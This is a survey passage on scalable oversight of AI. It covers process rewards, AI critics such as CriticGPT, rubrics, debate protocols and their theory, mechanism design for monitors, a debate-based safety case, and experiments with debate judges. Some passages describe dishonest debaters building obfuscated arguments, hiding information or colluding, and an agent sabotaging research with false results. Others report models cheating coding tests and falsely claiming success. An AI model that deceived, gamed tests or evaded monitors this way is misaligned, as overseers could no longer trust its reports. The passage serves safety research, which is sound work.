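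Later work tried to avoid using human labels. One method takes a partial solution, has a model finish it several times and counts how often it reaches the known answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used eight continuations per step when testing this method, and notes that it estimates how likely a step is to lead to success. This differs from checking whether the step is valid, because a wrong step gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step on a difficult route gets a low one. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) instead compares each calculation with a reference solution, which could penalise a valid solution that takes another route.

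Researchers also began to use step rewards in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, rewarded a model at the end of each reasoning step. This exposes the step scores to the same optimization pressure as any other reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as more informative than outcome rewards, but harder to collect and easier to exploit when badly specified. Partly for these reasons, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on the R1 reasoning model. Where a program can check the final answer, paying people to label steps now looks less attractive than it did in 2023. The argument for judging steps still applies to work such as a transit recommendation, which no program can check.

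### Critics, and the flaws they cannot describe

An AI critic is an assistant from the first level of the recursion that only looks for faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to critique short summaries, each covering one topic from a story or article. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when shown eight of the model's critiques than when working alone. With the critiques, they criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and rated those summaries lower.

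To check whether the extra flaws that judges found with critiques were real, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Judges found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so by their judgment assisted criticisms were about as likely to be valid. But most of the extra flaws were minor, and the task took people ten minutes at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether critiques help with work that a judge could not have done alone.

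Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could detect flaws it could not describe. They had it write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's estimate of the probability that each summary contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary and a person judged how serious the criticism was. If the first method picks better summaries, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques do not convey.

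That is what happened with summaries, and the gap did not shrink as the models became more capable. Critiques worked better on simple addition and multiple-choice reading questions, so the gap depends on the task. A gap also doesn't prove that the model has detected particular flaws that it fails to report. It might have learned to recognise the writing style of people whose summaries tended to be bad, which would improve its estimates without helping it identify specific errors. Even so, if an assistant estimates a 90% chance of an error somewhere in the transit report's costings, the official at least knows which pages to read closely.

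### Bugs found and bugs invented

Two years later, OpenAI tried critics on its own training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. To get programs with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, then rated several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

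The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers estimated that a model without this special training would need about 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT's performance on inserted bugs.

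CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so more often than people. The researchers could adjust this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. Suppose a short critique lists four problems, of which three are real, and a long one lists ten, of which six are real. The long critique finds twice as many bugs, but the reviewer must reject four false alarms instead of one. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced by itself.

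Nobody knows which value of c is best for training. Finding out would require collecting separate sets of feedback and training a model on each, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They instead assumed that if reviewers catch more bugs, the model trained on their feedback will improve. They noted that this may not hold, because critics may introduce new biases even as they remove some human ones, and RLHF is especially vulnerable to systematic errors.

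In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The gap is partly due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Flagging suspicious answers is useful in itself, but the critiques may also have persuaded some contractors to give lower ratings than the answers deserved.

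The programs in these experiments usually fitted on a screen or two, but a serious fault in the transit report's forecasting code might be spread over a dozen files. Researchers have also extended the idea of AI critics by setting two critics against each other, which is the basis of debate, and by using weak critics to train stronger models.

### Written principles and rubrics

An AI can also judge answers itself, instead of advising a human judge as a critic does. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticises it according to a principle written by people, such as avoiding harmful advice, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI picks whichever of two answers better follows a principle. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, which replace human comparisons about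 harmfulness.

Rubrics make the instructions more specific. A rubric for the transit report might award five points for giving the total cost of both designs, three for including maintenance and two for discussing delays. If an AI grader finds that a report does the first two, the reward is 8 out of 10. A rubric divides the judge's work in a fixed way, so it has the weakness that Leike's team identified. The grader takes no points off for a forged source unless somebody wrote that into the rubric, so training a model on the score does not discourage it from forging sources.

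Developers' reports from 2025 show both methods in use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback and Constitutional AI among the techniques used to train them. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 describes a critic that compares the model's answers using several rubrics, and DeepSeek's report on V3.2 describes a reward model that grades answers to general tasks with a separate rubric for each prompt. None of these reports gives enough detail to tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from each source of feedback.

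*Comprehension Audits* nevertheless found no documented case of a leading company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Both can be true, because replacing a human judge with an AI mainly saves human labour. That helps when judges are short of time, but not when neither the rubric's writers nor the grader can recognise a bad passenger forecast.

### Whether errors compound

All these methods combine many small judgements, so small error rates compound. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, each step would need to be right about 99.99% of the time.

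The book summaries showed this kind of decline, and so did Christiano's artificial tasks, even though the questions were split perfectly. Answers at each level were slightly less accurate than those at the level below because each relied on several lower-level answers. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate in recursive reward modelling, but hoped that developers could reduce them by using groups of AIs or by training some to look for mistakes.

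Redundancy can help a great deal. Suppose three assistants check each of the 100 steps and the majority decides. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.03% of steps, and the chance of getting all 100 right rises from 37% to 97%. But if half of each assistant's errors come from a weakness that all three share, the chance is only about 60%, and if they share every error, it stays at 37%. Goel finds that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, which would make redundancy less effective.

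The 37% figure can also be too pessimistic. It assumes that every step is essential and that nobody notices a mistake later. A wrong page number in one of the transit report's 400 citations would not change the recommendation, and if the cost of a tunnel were out by a factor of ten, someone would probably notice that the total looked odd. The errors to worry about are those that change the conclusion without making anything look wrong, and a simple calculation of reliability does not show how common they are.

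### Whether the assistants deserve trust

Recursive reward modelling resembles a proof by induction. If the first assistant is trustworthy, and each trustworthy assistant helps people train another trustworthy one, all of them are trustworthy. But the first assistant learned from the same human feedback that can reward convincing mistakes. If people approve of source checks that sound thorough, the official may rely on an assistant that has learned to make its checks sound thorough, whether or not they are.

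In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise this worry about an especially demanding task. Several AI developers and researchers hope to use AI agents to study how to make the next generation of AI safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly working against its developers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it.

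They argue that splitting up a safety assessment produces some questions that a person can settle, such as whether an experiment's code runs correctly. Experts disagree about others, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a much larger one, and there is no obvious way to split these further. The proposals for amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assumed that a person could give a clear and correct verdict on each part.

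Putting the parts back together is a separate difficulty. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are mistaken could be about 10%. Each study's stated uncertainty might be accurate, so checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the problem. The transit report would have the same flaw if its estimates of revenue, crowding and environmental benefit all depended on one passenger forecast.

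Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than human ones, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, according to developers' figures that the paper cites. These cases show that an assistant's account of its own work needs checking, but they are weaker evidence for errors that nobody can detect, since the developers detected these.

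Some replies predate the paper. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues argued that splitting a question only has to help, even if it doesn't work well. If ten copies of an AI working together do 10% better than one copy, the AI can learn from them, and the process can repeat. They also pointed out that organisations of fallible people regularly manage work that no member could do alone. Bowkis and colleagues agree that decomposition is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of safety research.

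The 2018 argument is stronger for training than for a final decision. Training can make use of a team that does 10% better, but a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model needs to know how likely the assessment is to be right. Human organisations also rely on finding out when they were wrong. For example, a city that overestimates its tram passengers will see empty trams and can plan the next line differently. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety lacks a safe equivalent, because the first sign of a mistaken assessment could be the harm it was meant to prevent. Their objection is therefore much weaker for ordinary work, where mistakes are visible and tolerable, than for the decisions that scalable oversight was ultimately meant to support.

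One remedy they propose is to have an agent design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the first would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would then have far less to read and fewer hidden connections to consider. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, the new studies could share it too, even if the second agent predicted every conclusion correctly.

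## How debate between AI systems is meant to work

A judge who relies on a single AI critic cannot easily tell a real flaw from an invented one. In debate, the system under criticism can respond and the critic can reply, until the two disagree about something simple enough for the judge to settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided.

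### The rules and the premise

Two AI systems play, often copies of the same model. The paper calls them Alice and Bob.

1. Both players see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One suggested instruction is to choose whichever player "said the most useful true thing".
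5. One player's win is the other's loss, and training makes each player better at winning.

Suppose a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would pick Bob if the debate stopped here. Alice then points out that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until neither can add anything that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Bob wins, because she has conceded that Alaska was the wrong answer.

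Each reply attacks one point, and refuting a single point is enough to win, so the players never go through every consideration about Alaska and Bali. This keeps the debate short even when the full case for an answer would be enormous. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, a developer can skip the debate and use the answers directly.

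Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. If that is true, a player who lies gives the opponent an easy win, so the best strategy is to be honest. Irving and colleagues think the premise should be tested in each setting. It could fail if judges cling to a false belief or cannot follow the refutation.

### From a million steps to one

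Suppose a company's ledger contains 1,048,576 transactions. Alice says the closing balance is £5 million, and Bob disagrees. The judge doesn't have time to add up all the entries, but everyone accepts the opening balance.

Alice must now state the balance halfway through, after transaction 524,288. If Bob disputes this figure, the debate moves to the first half of the ledger, and if he accepts it, to the second half. Either way, the remaining stretch is half as long, and the players agree on the balance at its start but not at its end. After ten exchanges 1,024 transactions are left, and after 20 there is only one. Alice might then have to claim that a balance of £312 and a deposit of £30 make £352, which the judge can see is wrong.

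If the closing balance is right and Alice gives correct figures throughout, Bob ends up disputing a correct sum and loses. So the judge can tell whether a million-step calculation is right by checking one addition. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large number and for simulating a physical process. The procedure doesn't work if the steps involve chance, because Alice could pick a series of random outcomes that each look plausible but are extremely improbable together.

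The judge's work grows very slowly with the size of the problem, since doubling the ledger adds only one exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows more generally that, for any problem that debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only about log *n* pieces of the transcript, where *n* is the size of the problem.

### What a judge can decide in theory

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, offers a way to compare debate with other ways of helping a judge. The comparison treats the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

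This judge can confirm the answer to any problem in a class called NP when one adviser supplies a proof. The round-trip problem that Leike and colleagues used as an analogy is in NP. If two perfect players debate, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe that it is much larger.

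The board game Go shows where the extra power comes from. A written proof that Black can win from some position might have to cover every reply White could make, then every reply after that. But if two perfect players start from that position and play one game, a novice can count the score and learn who had the winning position. In symbols, Alice wins a debate about a question q when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

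Here H is the judge's verdict, and ∃ and ∀ alternate as they did in recursive reward modelling. Alice chooses x₀ and x₂, and Bob chooses x₁ and x₃. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rule H without error and is not swayed by charm or persistence. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They worry that people may not be able to follow arguments built on unfamiliar concepts, and that a single line of argument may be a poor way to settle questions that depend on many pieces of weak evidence.

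Training might not produce perfect play. Two honest debaters could lose the ability to expose lies because neither ever encounters any, and then one of them could start lying and win. Rewarding both for appearing honest would not help, because they could agree on a lie.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter most. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. The researchers changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to exploit them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To address this, the researchers added cross-examination. With AI debaters, this means saving a copy of the debater that made the statement and letting the opponent ask that copy what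 it meant.

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which sub-claim to challenge. If the judge checks one at random, there is a 99% chance of missing the error, in which case Alice wins. The ledger debate worked only because Bob knew the correct balance at every halfway point.

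Such arguments are not hard to build. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks some statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues for two sub-claims, "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false one is the implication, and otherwise it is A. Alice can then split both sub-claims in a similar way to get four, still with exactly one false. After seven rounds, she has 128 sub-claims, only one of which is false.

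Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and much of modern encryption relies on that being infeasible.

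In this example, the honest debater might persuade the judge that the opponent has chosen a suspiciously difficult route. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell when a debater had done this. If a judge refused to trust any long argument in which a single error would be fatal, the judge would also reject many honest arguments. A dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, and the judge would hear much the same exchange as when an honest debater says this about a flawed argument.

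Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust roughly those claims whose full supporting argument the debaters could write out for checking. This class is formally called MA, which is NP with some randomness allowed in the checking. In theory, debate then loses most of its advantage over a proof from a single adviser. They expected amplification to have the same problem, because a model may split a question into smaller ones that it cannot answer.

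### Writing out the whole argument

In one reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit and try to save the judge time within it. They require Alice to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. A claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X no longer counts as a step, and Alice could never finish writing out the search needed to support it.

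Doubly efficient debate gets its name because the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The method has three main conditions. First, the AI must be able to write a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. Second, the debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately, because Bob has to know which step people would reject. Third, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to variation in people's judgements. The researchers measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion may shift by at most K points.

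One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob challenges this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of judgements can be constant and still be large. The published protocol for variable judgements needs about 20 million samples of the disputed step when K = 1. Much of that comes from generous constants in the proof, and a practical version could use far fewer. But the number grows with the square of K, and K can be as large as the number of steps if small shifts in judgement accumulate over a long argument.

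### Estimating where the flaw might be

Writing everything out loses the main advantage of the ledger debate, which was that nobody had to set out a million steps for the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to recover this advantage by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if the direction is right, and loses points in the same proportion if it is wrong.

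In the example with one hidden error among 100 sub-claims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Alice might pick one sub-claim and say that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the sub-claim is true and Alice gains 0.01, and in the remaining case Alice loses 0.99, so the average gain is zero. Alice also receives a reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the main claim, but gets nothing here because Bob has correctly put it at 0%. Alice therefore gains nothing on average from the false argument, even though nobody has found the error.

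A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, in which all 100 sub-claims are true. An honest Alice can point to any of them as underestimated, but she gains only 0.01 for exposing an estimate that made a true conclusion look false. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes in each later round, which works well only if small errors in the sub-claims cannot overturn the conclusion.

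Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to guarantee that the conclusion is wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether a majority do, then ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer.

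The difference is large in training. If a debate passes through three levels of sub-claims after the opening claim, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average score of at least 1/ρ⁴, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1 point. That is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100, which is far too small a signal to train on.

Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim in an honest argument correctly. Each round must contain only a few sub-claims, because the bound on Bob's computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in the round. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100, so a long list would have to be split into small groups over several rounds. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but not how to train Bob to find it, because the procedure that constructs the strategy needs the correct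 answers at every step.

If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice can lose, although Bob can still defeat a dishonest one. The protocol therefore cannot distinguish a fragile but correct argument from an obfuscated one, and rejects both. This is a safe way to fail, but it could exclude a lot of useful work, including most long mathematical proofs, which the researchers suggest checking by computer. Their first version had an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

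### When the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

These results mostly concern whether a winning honest strategy exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters can find one through training. They argue that a powerful AI's advantage over people may come less from faster computation than from having learned more about the world, which makes learning the central problem.

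In the researchers' model, each round starts with a new question. One debater proposes an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept, and they see only the verdicts, never the correct answers. The researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

The usual goal of winning as often as possible can fail here. Take a yes-or-no question with two possible arguments, only one of which is decisive. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument, the judge believes whatever the responder says, so a responder that always agrees never corrects the mistake. This responder still counts as optimal, because no response can win when the proposer has a decisive argument, and every response strategy therefore has the same worst-case record. The proposer starts with the wrong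 answer and the weaker argument a quarter of the time, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. Penalising the responder only for losses it could have avoided reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however many rounds they play.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem in which opposing debaters can be wrong on half the questions even with this better goal, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. However, their cooperating debaters already share the aim of finding the truth, which debate is supposed to instil. Irving's team also chose opposing debaters partly because cooperating ones could collude.

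The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. If debaters make at most *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, then a judge who gives *k* wrong verdicts can cause every learner to make on the order of *k* × *d* mistakes on some problems. If *d* is 20, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong 20% of the time, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer except in the 1% of cases that are corrupted, the error rate can approach 1%. These results come from artificial worst cases, so they do not show how sensitive real debate training would be to a judge's errors.

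### Oversight as a problem of incentives

Economists use mechanism design to choose rules under which self-interested participants produce a result the designer wants. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply it to AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer doesn't know. One of their examples replaces the two debaters with a strong AI system that acts and a weak AI monitor that oversees it and may have aims of its own.

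The ideal action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the strong system can observe. The strong system wants to overshoot it by *b*, and the monitor wants it to overshoot by *w*. The monitor can detect *b*, perhaps by reading the system's reasoning. The human's loss is the square of the final error. With *w* at 0.1, their formulas give these average losses:

| What the monitor can do | Loss if the strong system is unbiased | Loss if it overshoots by 0.3 |
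|---|---|---|
| Approve the system or impose a fixed action | 0 | 0.090 |
| Restrict the range of actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the system's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the rewards gets exactly the overshoot that best serves its objective. This helps the human if the strong system is badly biased but otherwise does harm. With these figures, letting the monitor set the rewards is the best option when the chance of a biased system exceeds about 12%.

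Bergemann and colleagues then design a menu of rewards under which even a biased monitor does best by reporting *b* accurately. If it misreports, the strong system sometimes takes an extreme action that harms the monitor more than misreporting could benefit it. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. But the design assumes that the monitor detects *b* perfectly. An honest monitor whose estimate was off by 0.05 would trigger the extreme action about 5% of the time, so the scheme also punishes honest mistakes.

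Another of their examples is closer to debate. Two agents with opposing biases each choose an action, and their rewards depend on the gap between the two actions. If the designer knows exactly how one agent's bias relates to the other's, the designer can work out both biases from the gap and set rewards that almost cancel them. A designer would rarely know this about two real AI systems.

### A safety case built on debate

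Even a sound debate protocol would be only part of the argument that an AI system is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what else it would take in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument has four premises:

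1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A developer can partly test whether the agent is good at debate by measuring how often it wins and how accurate its judges are. But beating the available opponents doesn't show that training has found the best strategy. The sketch requires guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies, and those guarantees are missing. Irving's team knew of no theory explaining why self-play should reliably reach optimal play, and a model might also avoid trying behaviour that training would reinforce.

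The link between skill and honesty has the most theory behind it, but all of that theory depends on assumptions. There is little evidence that real research questions have stable arguments, or that people can judge the final steps without systematic errors. The lack of evidence about human judgment is especially serious for safety research, where Bowkis and colleagues argue that people cannot reach a clear verdict on some questions even after splitting them up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters might hide information in the sub-claims they choose.

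The premise that an agent will stay honest during deployment has the weakest support. The debate theorems describe which answers earn rewards, but they provide no evidence about how an agent will behave when its work or opportunities change. Continued training could correct a gradual decline in honesty, but a developer would need to show that it does so before the decline causes serious damage.

Some jobs tolerate errors better than others, so a developer would have to gather evidence about error tolerance for each use. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate applies to answers on average. Even if 95% of answers were guaranteed to be correct, the most important ones could still be wrong. A research programme that repeats its experiments can tolerate a few false results, but a single error by an agent that controls access to the company's most dangerous model might be enough to cause serious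 harm.

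## What experiments with debate have found

Experiments on debate have mostly been simpler than the protocols in the theory. Two people or AI systems exchange a few speeches about a question with a known answer, and a judge who doesn't know the answer decides who is right. Debate helped judges most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When everyone saw the same material, it usually helped less, and several studies found no benefit. Irving's team had proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but until 2026 researchers mostly tested it with debaters not trained to win.

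### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers to questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Bowman's team also used, in front of judges without full access to the story. The arguments did not help the judges answer the questions, whether the debate lasted one turn (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*) or two (*Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*).

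*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, reported better results a year later with longer exchanges. Human debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. Their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

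In the 2024 paper *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan and colleagues had AI debaters write several versions of an argument and kept the one most likely to convince an AI judge. This helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. Quanta Magazine reported that weaker models judging these debates were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% in tests without debate. Human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy.

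Consultancy was easy to beat in that study. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The consultant was wrong in half the cases, so a judge that rejected only a tenth of its answers could be right at most about 60% of the time.

In some of Khan's tests, the judge could also see quotations verified against the story. Suppose the debaters disagree about why a ship's captain turned back, and one quotes the first mate threatening mutiny. The judge can be sure the threat is in the story without trusting either debater, and needs only ordinary reading skill to weigh it. A debater can still quote selectively, but the opponent has the same text and can quote what was left out. Quotations don't help in the same way when the debate is about a mathematical proof, because the judge can see every line and still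 not know whether it is valid.

### When everyone sees the same problem

Google DeepMind researchers tested this harder case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI models as both debaters and judges. They kept the questions about a story the judge couldn't read, and added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on the other tasks were mixed. A replication with seven models found much the same, and also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate only when the judge lacked the text.

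Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help a judge who can see everything. In their version, one model proposes a solution, and a critic based on the same model decides whether to agree. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects the solution. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They first tested five pairs of models on programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Debate raised macro-F1, their balanced measure of the judge's verdicts, by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.

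A follow-up post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics tasks and reported plain accuracy figures. Accuracy rose by about 11 points on the grid puzzles for both pairs tested, by 7.6 points on programming for the larger Qwen models, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points on mathematics for two pairs. The other three combinations of models and task showed no significant change.

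Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. For the three pairs that benefited in the first set of tests, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This helps training more than accepting more correct solutions would, because accepting a wrong solution rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

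Debate helped in those tests when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true of every pair. The judge also had to check the critic's claims. When the smaller gpt-oss model was the judge and reached a correct verdict under consultancy, it had done its own checking 82% of the time. With a critic in the debate, that fell to 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments instead.

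Even the judges that benefited from debate may have been deferring to the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, which gained from debate, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to go wrong on harder questions, which probably explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from judges accepting without scrutiny the views of a critic that happened to be more accurate than they were, which would work as long as the critic was honest.

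The size of debate's gain also depends on what it is compared with. Full consultancy gives the proposer extra speeches to persuade the judge, which can make the judge's decisions worse. For the gpt-oss models on mathematics, debate scored higher than full consultancy (macro-F1 of 0.746 against 0.682) but no higher than showing the judge only the solution (0.750). For Gemini models on the grid puzzles, the critic did help, as macro-F1 was 0.719 when the judge saw only the solution and 0.906 with debate.

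Rebuttals did not improve results in any of these tests; one critique, with no reply from the proposer, did about as well as the full exchange. In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was "just a scaffolded grader", because a critic that is free to agree isn't an adversary. The objection seems right. The results are good evidence for asking a strong model for a second opinion, but they provide little evidence about what happens when one debater is trying to deceive the judge.

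### People who already hold a view

The judges in Michael's experiment had no opinions about the stories, which they had never read, and his team noted that it had not tested debate on judges with strong prior views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study in which 507 people each judged one debate. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. A recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, played both debaters, and each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words.

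In the debate group, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started ten points lower, comparing the final scores is more cautious than comparing the changes. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so these judges were still far from reliable.

Simple methods can get more accurate answers from such judges. When the researchers combined independent verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving confident judges more weight raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another made no difference. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

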